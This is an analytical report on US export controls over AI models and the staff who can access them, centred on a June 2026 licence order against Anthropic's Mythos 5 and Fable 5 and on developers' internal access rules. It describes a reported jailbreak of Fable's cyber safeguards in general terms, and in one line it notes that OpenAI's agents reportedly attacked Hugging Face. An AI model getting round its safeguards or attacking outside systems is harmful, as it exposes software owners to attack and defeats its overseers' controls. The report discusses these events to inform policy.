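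This is one of the few places where the rule distinguishes visitors, who usually keep their posts at home, from new employees, who have usually resigned from theirs. However, a university is listed because of evidence about the institution, which doesn't show whether a particular visitor intends to leak, and the listing affects everyone who still works there.

Section 744.6 is the only end-use control here that applies regardless of nationality. It prohibits "US persons" from performing any contract, service or job that they know may assist a chemical or biological weapons programme. The term includes US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, and anyone physically in the United States. A US citizen who took an evaluation transcript to such a programme could therefore break this rule, although showing that citizen the transcript at work would not be a deemed export.

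The controls in part 744 also leave a large gap. They cover weapons, military and intelligence uses, certain organisations, and chip-making, but not helping a foreign company build a better chatbot. If an employer knows that an engineer will take unlisted training code to a Chinese AI company, that alone does not mean it needs a licence to give the engineer access, provided the Chinese company is not on the Entity List and has no military role. The employer could still dismiss the engineer or go to court over trade secrets. A Chinese civilian intelligence agency falls under section 744.21, whose general prohibition does not cover unlisted code. Section 744.22 does cover unlisted code, but only for military intelligence.

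### A Canadian, an Indian and a Chinese researcher

A Canadian employee, an Indian contractor and a Chinese visiting fellow at a US developer each ask for the same two files. None of them is a permanent resident of the United States or any third country. The first file is unpublished training code that matches no entry on the Commerce Control List. The second is a transcript of a dangerous-capability evaluation that includes some listed technology. The example assumes that this technology needs a licence for India and China but not for Canada, and that no licence exception applies.

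| | Training code | Evaluation transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian employee | No licence | No licence |
| Indian contractor | No licence | Licence needed |
| Chinese visiting fellow | No licence | Licence needed |

All three may read the training code, although the code could be worth more to a foreign competitor than the transcript. The developer can restrict access to the code under its own rules, but the deemed export rule gives no reason to do so. The developer could also remove the listed passages from the transcript and show the rest to everyone.

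Permanent residence can remove the licence requirement. If the Chinese fellow received a green card, they would no longer be a foreign person and could read the transcript without a licence. If they had instead become a permanent resident of Canada, the release would count as an export to Canada, which would not need a licence either. Neither change is new evidence about the fellow's intentions. The government does check green card applicants, but immigration officials do not assess whether a person is fit to handle weapons-related technology at a particular company.

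Whether a licence is required also depends on the technology. The EAR require a licence for every country, including Canada, for technology to develop or produce certain dangerous pathogens. If the transcript contained such instructions, all three people would need a licence, but a US colleague with no need to see the file would not.

If the fellow were on leave from a university on the Entity List, and the university's entry covered all items subject to the EAR, the developer would need a licence to release even the unlisted training code to the fellow. The same could apply to the Indian contractor while still on the staff of a listed organisation, but not after leaving it. The developer would also need a licence to release the transcript to any of the three if it knew that person meant to use it for a biological weapon, and BIS would refuse the licence if the release made a material contribution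 to the weapon.

### The 2007 committee

Critics had objected to the nationality test long before frontier AI. The Commerce Department's Deemed Export Advisory Committee, chaired by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, concluded in *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007) that the rule no longer served its purpose well and that the government should replace it. Much of the world's leading research was by then taking place outside the United States, so refusing a foreign scientist access to American technology often failed to keep the knowledge from their country. It could also drive away scientists whom American laboratories needed.

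The committee proposed a shorter list of technologies, regularly reviewed by outside experts, and a simpler procedure for organisations that had earned the government's trust. It also thought a person's latest citizenship was poor evidence of loyalty, and wanted officials to consider a fuller record, including where someone was born, where they had lived and what they had done.

The proposed shorter list would free many researchers from the rule, but the fuller inquiry would be more intrusive for those still under it. Counting country of birth would also restrict some people whom the present rule lets through, such as a Chinese-born scientist who is now a Canadian citizen. This would still judge people by category unless officials also found cause for concern in their conduct. BIS did not adopt the country-of-birth proposal and still goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent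 residence.

### When a model's answer is controlled technology

The deemed export rule suits documents because someone can classify a document before anyone opens it, but a language model can write a new one in reply to each question. Khawam and Schnabel argued that a model's output can be controlled technology, depending on the exchange. The law defines technology by what the information is for, so it makes no difference whether an engineer or a model wrote it. If an answer contains unpublished information necessary to produce a listed item, showing it to a foreign person in the United States may be a deemed export.

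The risk is greatest in dangerous-capability evaluations, where testers try to draw out this kind of answer. A foreign tester who succeeds may receive controlled technology from the model even though the developer never put it in a file. Khawam and Schnabel add that internal models are more likely to give such answers because their safeguards are weaker. Section 734.15 supports their argument because it also covers acts that cause a release to oneself.

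Their conclusion does not make the whole model a controlled item. Most employees will never ask for or receive weapons information, and an answer that repeats a published textbook is probably outside the EAR. An answer is harder to classify if it combines several public facts into a method that nobody had published in that form, similar to what the government alleged in its 1979 case against *The Progressive*. A model may also produce confidently worded instructions that do not work, and a compliance officer would need expert help to decide whether they contain information "necessary" to make anything.

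Ordinary access logs record who opened which file, so they miss controlled information that a model generates on request. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want developers to log prompts and the model's replies as part of a technology control plan, an employer's written procedure for handling controlled technology. These logs can deter misuse and support a voluntary report to the government. But unless a filter checks answers before they appear, the logs record a release only after it has happened.

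Some answers may fall under arms-export law instead. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control "technical data" about weapons and other military items, and are stricter than the EAR about nationality. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the ITAR treat a release to a person as an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residence. The EAR count only the most recent citizenship or permanent residence. A former Chinese citizen who is now a British citizen therefore counts as British under the EAR, but as both British and Chinese under the ITAR.

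The ITAR also have a licensing policy of denial for China, so an employer that applied for a license for a Chinese citizen would almost certainly be refused, whatever the person's record. The same application under the EAR may be approved with conditions. Neither restriction applies to US permanent residents (green card holders), because they are not foreign persons under either set of rules.

Developers cannot always tell in advance whether a model's answer will be EAR technology or ITAR technical data. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that developers may have to keep some Chinese citizens away from work meant to produce weapons-related answers, such as certain chemical and biological evaluations. They would not bar the same people from using the model for other work.

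Even a narrow restriction could affect a substantial part of the workforce that developers recruit from. Khawam and Schnabel cite the think tank MacroPolo's finding that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China. The number who would need a licence at a US developer is smaller, because some of these researchers are US citizens or green-card holders, whom the rule does not restrict, and many work outside the United States. No partner-country exception is available for those who would need a licence.

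### The list entry for model weights and its removal

The Commerce Control List briefly had an entry for model weights. BIS created the entry, ECCN 4E091, in January 2025 as part of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations.

This was a category test by subject, based on how much computing a developer had used and not on whether the model could help with a weapon or an attack. A computing threshold is easy to check, since developers know roughly how much they have used, and it applies before anyone has tested the model. But it is only a rough guide to danger and becomes less accurate over time. If methods kept improving at the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, a developer in May 2026 could match a January 2025 threshold model with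 a quarter of the operations, and the new model would fall outside the entry.

The entry also had implications for staff because BIS classified weights as technology, and releasing technology to a foreign person can be a deemed export. Without a specific exemption, a developer would have needed to check the nationality of everyone with access to a covered model's weights, including people who had helped to train it. With an exemption, the entry would have controlled only shipments abroad and would not have affected an insider until the weights left the country.

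The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so neither outcome had any practical effect. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds it, effective on publication, which is scheduled for 19 November 2026. The entry stopped no known leak and required no developer to apply for a licence, so it offers no evidence about how a control on weights would have worked.

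The November rule replaced the old framework with narrower controls on advanced chips. A new section, 744.24, requires a licence when an exporter knows that the chips are headed for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If the data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator will need a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case.

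The switch from a list entry to a knowledge test is only partly a move from a category test to a misuse test. An exporter under section 744.24 needs to know who the customer is and where its parent company is based, but needs no sign that the customer plans to do harm. A Chinese hospital group that wanted to train a model to read X-rays would meet the description as readily as an arms manufacturer. BIS made one exception based on use, for commercial recommender systems that online shops and social media companies run, because it does not consider them the same threat. The rule also adds a purely geographical requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS believes present a higher risk of diversion. Shipments to US-headquartered companies there are exempt if they meet reporting conditions.

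The new section covers chips, not people's knowledge. BIS lists "algorithmic theft" among the threats that advanced models could support, but controlling a foreign data centre does not stop an insider in California from copying an algorithm. At most, it limits the computing power the thief's client has to use it.

With ECCN 4E091 gone, the Commerce Control List has no entry specifically for frontier model weights. A developer can normally show them to a Chinese employee without a licence unless an end-use control applies, such as one triggered by an employer on the Entity List. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a new list entry.

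## The June 2026 order barring foreign persons from two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access two of its AI models. The requirement applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States as well as to its customers. The government withdrew the requirement 18 days later. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

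### The release of Fable 5 and the warning from Amazon

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was a version of a stronger model, Mythos 5, with safeguards that stopped it from answering certain questions about cybersecurity and biology (Fortune, 2026). In April, Anthropic had shared an earlier Mythos model with only a limited group of companies and institutions because it was so good at finding security flaws in software, which attackers can exploit before the software's owner fixes them.

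Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of the blocked cyber abilities. The company expected people to find narrower jailbreaks, which work only in specific circumstances, and planned to catch them by monitoring use. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

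Within days Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, warned the government that someone could get past the safeguards. According to Cai and Haslett's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a White House official said that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Officials urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

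Anthropic's side describes a much more abrupt demand. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), a source familiar with the company said Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier notice of a national security threat.

### The letter of 12 June and the shutdown

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that day. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any export or transfer of Mythos 5 or Fable 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the copy quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He explicitly included deemed exports and threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

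Lutnick's order used the EAR's term "foreign person", so a green-card holder working at Anthropic in San Francisco did not need a licence, and an employee's birthplace made no difference. Anthropic's public statement, which used "foreign national", and some reports that the order limited the models to US citizens were therefore not quite accurate. The requirement also covered destinations. If using a model remotely counts as an export, Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve even a US citizen who logged in from London.

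This distinction affects estimates of how many staff the order shut out. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that a ban on foreign nationals excludes most engineers at US developers, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading companies are foreign-born. However, a foreign-born engineer may be a US citizen or permanent resident. Khawam and Schnabel cite a similar estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, a group that includes Americans who studied abroad. Figures for individual companies are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many Anthropic staff needed a licence.

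The company had no effective way to verify its users' nationality, according to Fortune (2026), so it switched off both models for every customer that night. It could have identified the foreign persons on its own staff more easily, since US employers have to check that each new employee is allowed to work in the country. But getting licences for them would have been slow, because BIS handles deemed-export applications one person at a time.

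Nearly a week later, many Anthropic employees still had little idea why the government had acted, according to a New York Times report cited in NDTV's *US order on AI models leaves Anthropic workers confused*. The shutdown also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the bodies that had tested Fable's safeguards. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the institute was still evaluating the two models at the time.

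### The exemption of 26 June and the withdrawal of 30 June

After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to the organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

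BIS withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The table shows when Anthropic needed a licence to give people in the United States access, based on the wording of the two letters and the withdrawal.

| Person in the United States | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen or permanent resident | No licence | No licence | No licence |
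| Anthropic's foreign employee | Licence for both models | Licence for Fable 5 only | No licence |
| Foreign employee of a listed partner | Licence for both models | Licence for Fable 5 only | No licence |
| Any other foreign person | Licence for both models | Licence for both models | No licence |

For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could therefore use the stronger model without a licence but not the weaker version with added safeguards. This makes little sense as a way to keep a secret from those employees, and more sense if officials were mainly worried about Fable's public release and had not thought much about staff separately.

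Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with new classifiers, which are programs that detect and block certain kinds of request. The classifiers blocked more cybersecurity tasks and at first diverted some ordinary coding work to an older model. The company also promised to give the government access to future models before release and to share information about jailbreaks. It was not clear which change or promise had persuaded officials to withdraw the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

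### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The power extends beyond military intelligence and a few named countries, so it is the more natural basis for a worldwide order. But it may require a procedure that the department did not follow. On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had completed the interagency and public notice process that they understood the same section to require. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they also asked whether the department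 had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

The second provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, is an end-use control, so it resembles a misuse test. It applies if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in a listed country such as China, Russia or Venezuela.

Lutnick used a provision meant to prevent misuse to restrict all foreign persons, whatever their nationality. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic, for example, needed a licence under a rule written for the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to those services but, according to Bloomberg, did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

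The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis in the public record for the government's fear that foreign military intelligence could use the models, given what they could reportedly do in a cyberattack. But it describes requiring a licence for every foreign person on that ground, whatever their country or purpose, as "without precedent".

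The government can defend the breadth of the order as a precaution against diversion. A Russian intelligence officer would not open an account in his own name and could work through a company in a third country. Since Anthropic could not check nationality, a restriction limited to a few countries would have been easy to evade. This argument is reasonable for anonymous customers but much weaker for employees, whom Anthropic had interviewed and whose activity it could log. An intelligence service could also have used an American intermediary, whom the order did not restrict.

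### Whether remote use is an export

Both provisions apply only if Anthropic was exporting or transferring something. When a customer in Toronto types a question into Fable 5, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer crosses the border. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes this as access to a capability without possession of the technology. He points out that export law developed around the movement of goods, software and technical information.

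The rules in force in June favour the critics. Users never see the model's weights or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a question and its answer as a release of the model's technology. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 also treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on the BIS website when it restricted Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown.

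Critics also cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, which suggests that lawmakers thought the agency lacked this power. The bill is weaker evidence than BIS's own opinions, since Congress sometimes legislates to settle doubt about whether an agency already has a power.

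The Commerce Department did not publicly explain its legal theory. It could base an argument on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model to copy its abilities. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If distillation can reproduce much of what a model does, the government could argue that giving someone access to the model amounts to handing over the technology.

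Harvard Law Review responds by comparing the models to ordinary software. Showing someone object code is not a deemed export under the EAR, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from it to source code. By the same reasoning, every question to a model should not count as a release just because someone could laboriously copy the model. Distillation also takes a very large number of questions, so it is a better reason to limit how many questions each user may ask than to exclude every foreign person.

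Rozenshtein, like Khawam and Schnabel, thinks the government could also argue that some individual answers are controlled technology. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, and he did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop, produce or use.

Anthropic might have had its own defence under the EAR, which exempt published software. Harvard Law Review considers it plausible that a model in such wide use would qualify. The exemption fits open models better than Fable 5, which anyone could use but nobody outside the company could download.

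BIS could have taken a more orderly route. Mayer Brown suggests using ECCN 0Y521, a holding category on the Commerce Control List, to publish technical thresholds for the models that concern the agency. Other developers would then know in advance whether a new model was likely to need a licence. BIS would still have to show that answering a question over the internet counts as releasing the model.

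### Staff who handle weights and staff who only ask questions

The legal position of Anthropic's foreign employees depended on what work they did. Some work directly with the weights. Showing the weights to a foreign person in the United States is probably a release of technology, and Rozenshtein calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls. Other employees only type questions into a model, much as customers do. If remote use is not a release, the government had no more authority to restrict those employees than to restrict customers in the United States. Lutnick's letter did not distinguish between the two groups.

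A letter limited to the weights, where the government's legal authority was strongest, would have caused much less disruption. Customers could have kept both models, and only the foreign employees who handled the weights would have needed licences. But Rozenshtein warns that even a restriction on weights could shut out researchers whom the company needed to fix the fault. It also would not have addressed Amazon's warning, which was about the models' answers to users' questions, because a user can exploit a jailbreak without access to the weights.

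That warning was also a poor reason to restrict employees. A jailbreak helps people whom the safeguards would otherwise stop, and an employee who could already use Mythos 5 did not need to bypass the extra safeguards on Fable. The risk that a foreign intelligence service might recruit an employee would be a better reason, but that risk existed before Fable's release, and Amazon's discovery did not increase it.

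### The government's case

Officials had a specific warning from Amazon, which had no obvious motive to exaggerate because it had invested heavily in Anthropic. Public reports described a method that gave access to serious cyber abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing working code to exploit them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic had itself warned that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, so officials did not have to rely only on Amazon's account of the abilities behind Fable's safeguards.

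They also had reason to hurry. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, and anyone else who found the same method could have used it immediately. An is-informed letter let them act without the notice and public comment that a new regulation normally requires.

The officials said they turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to act. Sacks alleged that Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak as not serious and refused to fix it (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Another official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (Transformer, *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*). A third blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI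 models*). But the officials who spoke to Cai and Haslett said Amodei had asked for more time and information, and declining to withdraw a product within hours is not necessarily a refusal to fix it.

Albergotti also reported, citing a single unnamed source, that the White House suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. If true, this would fit the military-intelligence ground much better than the jailbreak does. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned Chinese access to Mythos when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls. The company already prohibited use from within China, and the reported suspicion did not involve its staff.

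Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the procedure at a House hearing in July. He confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review and said that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. Kessler denied that the agency had acted on a phone call and said it had relied on an evaluation of the risks. He referred questions about technical assessment to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department (S&P Global, 2026).

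His answer is stronger for the end-use provision, which BIS normally enforces through letters, than for the emerging-technology power, where members of Congress had questioned whether the law required a wider process. Skipping the review saved time in an urgent situation, but it also took away a chance for another department to ask why an order about a public product should apply to the engineers who could repair it.

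### The critics' case

Anthropic's main objection was that the government had reacted to an ability that was already widely available. The technique Anthropic reviewed consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. The model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same level of ability. If that is right, a foreign attacker cut off from Fable could have switched immediately to a competitor's model.

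This was a company's assessment of its own product, but it had some outside support. A cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings said that Amazon's staff had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI", according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They complained that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

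Even so, a request that turned up minor flaws in one program might uncover serious ones in the software of a bank or a power company. The two sides disagreed about what the method could do, and the government did not publish evidence that could settle the question. Anthropic's later decision to block more cyber tasks is consistent with either account, because the company might have been fixing a real weakness or making a concession to settle the dispute.

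Critics also objected that the government had contradicted itself. It had tested the model before launch and then, according to the think tank CEPA, disabled it within 24 hours of a corporate complaint. The criticism has some merit, but a government that learns of a new fault may have good reason to reverse an approval. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and asked for a transparent process, set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". It said officials had given it only verbal evidence on the day of the order.

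Some suspected that the order was retaliation. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Sacks denied any link to the earlier dispute. OpenAI was also under pressure, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the government's request, but only Anthropic received a legal order.

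Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order also led foreign governments and companies to conclude that they should not depend on American AI. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese developer Z.ai released a model that anyone could download, which they count among the responses to the order. The timing may have helped Z.ai's marketing, but the company must have begun training the model before the shutdown. Their broader point is more convincing, since an organisation that has lost a service without warning has a reason to arrange an alternative.

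The order may have prevented some misuse, but only because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. If the company had been able to exclude only foreign persons, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak, and a Canadian engineer at Anthropic would have lost access to the model she was trying to repair.

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government over the order in Washington, DC, on 23 June. Anthropic was not a party to the case. Legion is an American company, but its developers include Canadians who work from Canada, and its product depended on Fable 5. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek a temporary halt to enforcement while the case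 continued.

Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. It also claimed that the models were "informational materials", which are exempt from certain sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to Harvard Law Review. Lutnick had not relied on that second law, so Legion's first argument addressed his order more directly.

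Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as the company's lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (31 July 2026). No court decided whether remote use of a model is an export. The *Progressive* case similarly ended without an appeal ruling after the government abandoned it.

A ruling for Legion might not have helped employees who handle model weights. Legion's Canadian developers worked outside the United States and used the model over the internet, whereas an engineer inside Anthropic may see the weights. A judge could have found that serving Legion's developers was not an export and still left the government free to require licences for that engineer.

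### The earlier proposal and the continuing threat

Foreign staff at other developers had reason to worry about the order even after its withdrawal. Before the 12 June letter, administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees at US AI companies from all frontier models, according to a report in The Information cited by Khawam and Schnabel. Industry objections reportedly kept the idea out of the executive order on AI that President Trump signed on 2 June. The executive order created a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release.

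The report does not prove that the letter to Anthropic was a second attempt at the same plan. Lutnick exempted the company's foreign employees at the first opportunity, before he restored public access, which suggests that keeping them away from the models was not his main aim. In the same month, a presidential memorandum offered to help AI companies vet their staff, which would let foreign employees keep their access. But the letter showed that the government could exclude foreign employees from a model within hours.

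Officials have since described this power as a way to make companies cooperate. At the July hearing, a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary arrangement. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

In an October 2026 interview with The Information, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He said they were, and cited earlier limits on encryption and on foreign nationals' use of technology. He also said that Anthropic had been under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Michael is also a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence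 Force, set up that month, where he is responsible for relations with the developers.

Used in this way, an export control removes people's access because of the conduct of the company's management, not their own. A foreign engineer with a clean record could lose access to a model because her chief executive refused a request from the White House, while her American colleagues kept theirs.

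## How AI developers limit what their own staff can see

AI developers also restrict their own staff without a government order, and usually without regard to nationality. They tie restrictions to a project, a dangerous ability that a model has shown in tests, or a type of asset such as model weights. Some publish their rules in frontier safety policies, which explain how a company tests its models for severe risks and responds to them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these policies. Eleven include measures to protect weights from theft, but far fewer specify which staff keep access.

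### Conjecture's written rule

In 2022 Conjecture, a small AI safety company in London, published the internal policy it had written to prevent leaks. Its staff studied how to make AI safe, and in doing so they might discover ways to make AI more powerful. Conjecture wanted to keep those discoveries from speeding up other developers. The policy had three levels:

- Secret information could go only to people named on a list.
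- Private information could go to a group, such as Conjecture's staff or another research organisation.
- Public information could go to anyone.

Code that trained a model faster was an obvious thing for Conjecture to keep secret. Staff also could not reveal that Conjecture was using a published technique for faster training, because that would draw attention to the technique.

The project leader and the "infohazard coordinator", chief executive Connor Leahy, chose each project's secrecy level when it began. Leahy had access to every secret. Anyone could ask to make a new project secret, and Leahy had to agree unless he could justify refusing. Each secret or private project had a document recording who knew about it and what they could mention to others.

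Someone who wanted to bring a colleague into a secret project first asked the project leader and then told the other members, who could object. Leahy settled disputes and could veto someone everyone else had accepted. A project could become public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted advisers outside the company agreed.

Conjecture's policy covered employees, interns and outside collaborators. The company would dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior managers, but promised to be lenient about mistakes. It designed the policy to prevent accidental leaks and left protection against spies to other policies.

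Conjecture used simple arithmetic to explain why it would not trust the whole company with every secret. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.99^30, or 74%. At 95% per person, it falls to 21%. By the same calculation, a group of five people at 95% would keep the secret 77% of the time. This assumes that people leak independently, which is doubtful if they share an office and habits, but telling fewer people still lowers the risk of a leak, even when none of them is suspect.

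Conjecture acknowledged that secrecy makes it harder for managers to direct research, avoid duplicated work and check that people are doing something useful. The company classed whole projects as secret because people can keep track of one large secret more easily than a hundred small ones. This meant hiding some harmless findings along with the dangerous ones.

The policy was weaker as a check on the people in charge. By default, staff were to discuss secret and private projects aloud and write down as little as possible, which left less for a thief to copy but also fewer records for an investigator. Leahy would decide whether a leak had been intentional. If he was the suspect, the decision would pass to the next person in the company's chain of succession.

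### OpenAI's restrictions by project

OpenAI adopted a need-to-know practice called "tenting", according to unnamed people close to the company who spoke to the Financial Times. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarised their account. Only staff whom the company had "read in" to a project could see its code and data or discuss it. OpenAI had used the practice for o1, a model it released in 2024. The public accounts do not establish who approves each person or whether contractors can be read in.

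The rule made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. One person told the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing". OpenAI later began to give people access to only the parts of a project they needed. This need-to-know rule is more precise, but someone has to decide in advance which parts a person needs, and a researcher looking for an unexpected fault may not know which parts those are.

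OpenAI's tents may have covered less than their description suggests, given Reuters' report about the company's shared code repository. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI restricted access to a few important projects and left ordinary code open to staff.

### Restrictions that depend on a model's abilities

Meta bases access to a model on how much it would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. In the version of its Frontier AI Framework quoted by METR, only a core research team may access a high-risk model, and only a small number of experts may access a critical-risk one. A critical-risk model would enable an attack that people could not otherwise carry out. Meta promises to stop development if it cannot reduce that risk. For moderate-risk models, security depends on how the company plans to release them.

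These levels restrict access by role once the company has measured the model's abilities. They don't specify how many experts count as "a small number", whether those experts include safety staff, or whether they can include contractors. Microsoft's rule does include safety staff. It limits access to the weights of its most capable models to core research, safety and security teams.

Limits based on a model's risk level also start late, because trainers and testers have already used the model by the time that level is known. NVIDIA partly avoids this problem by restricting a model's weights to "essential personnel" as soon as it shows frontier abilities, before release.

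Google DeepMind sets a security level for each dangerous ability but does not specify which staff may have access. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which METR quoted in December 2025, recommends level 2 for models that give significant help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI development. It recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of Google's AI researchers, but only as a step the whole industry would have to take.

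Google based these levels on RAND's, which run from 1 to 5 according to the attackers a company should be able to stop. RAND first includes insiders at level 3, together with organised cybercrime groups. If Google uses the levels in the same way, the security it recommends for a model that helps with biological weapons is not meant to stop a determined insider. Google may use stronger controls in practice, but the framework does not commit it to them.

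### The pause of Astra work

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached "Critical" cyber ability. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model has reached this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights.

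Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra training runs and evaluations were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The strictest requirements also covered all other cyber-related work. Separately, OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and was holding back its largest planned training run. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

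During the pause, staff could run Astra experiments only in environments that met the requirements, regardless of their seniority or record. OpenAI was mainly worried about what the model might do, since its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face the month before. But the pause also limited how staff could use an unreleased model, without any evidence against them.

OpenAI acknowledged that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It tried to protect safety work by moving safety experiments to the new environments first. This is a useful precedent because a security pause can prolong the danger it is meant to contain if it also stops safety work.

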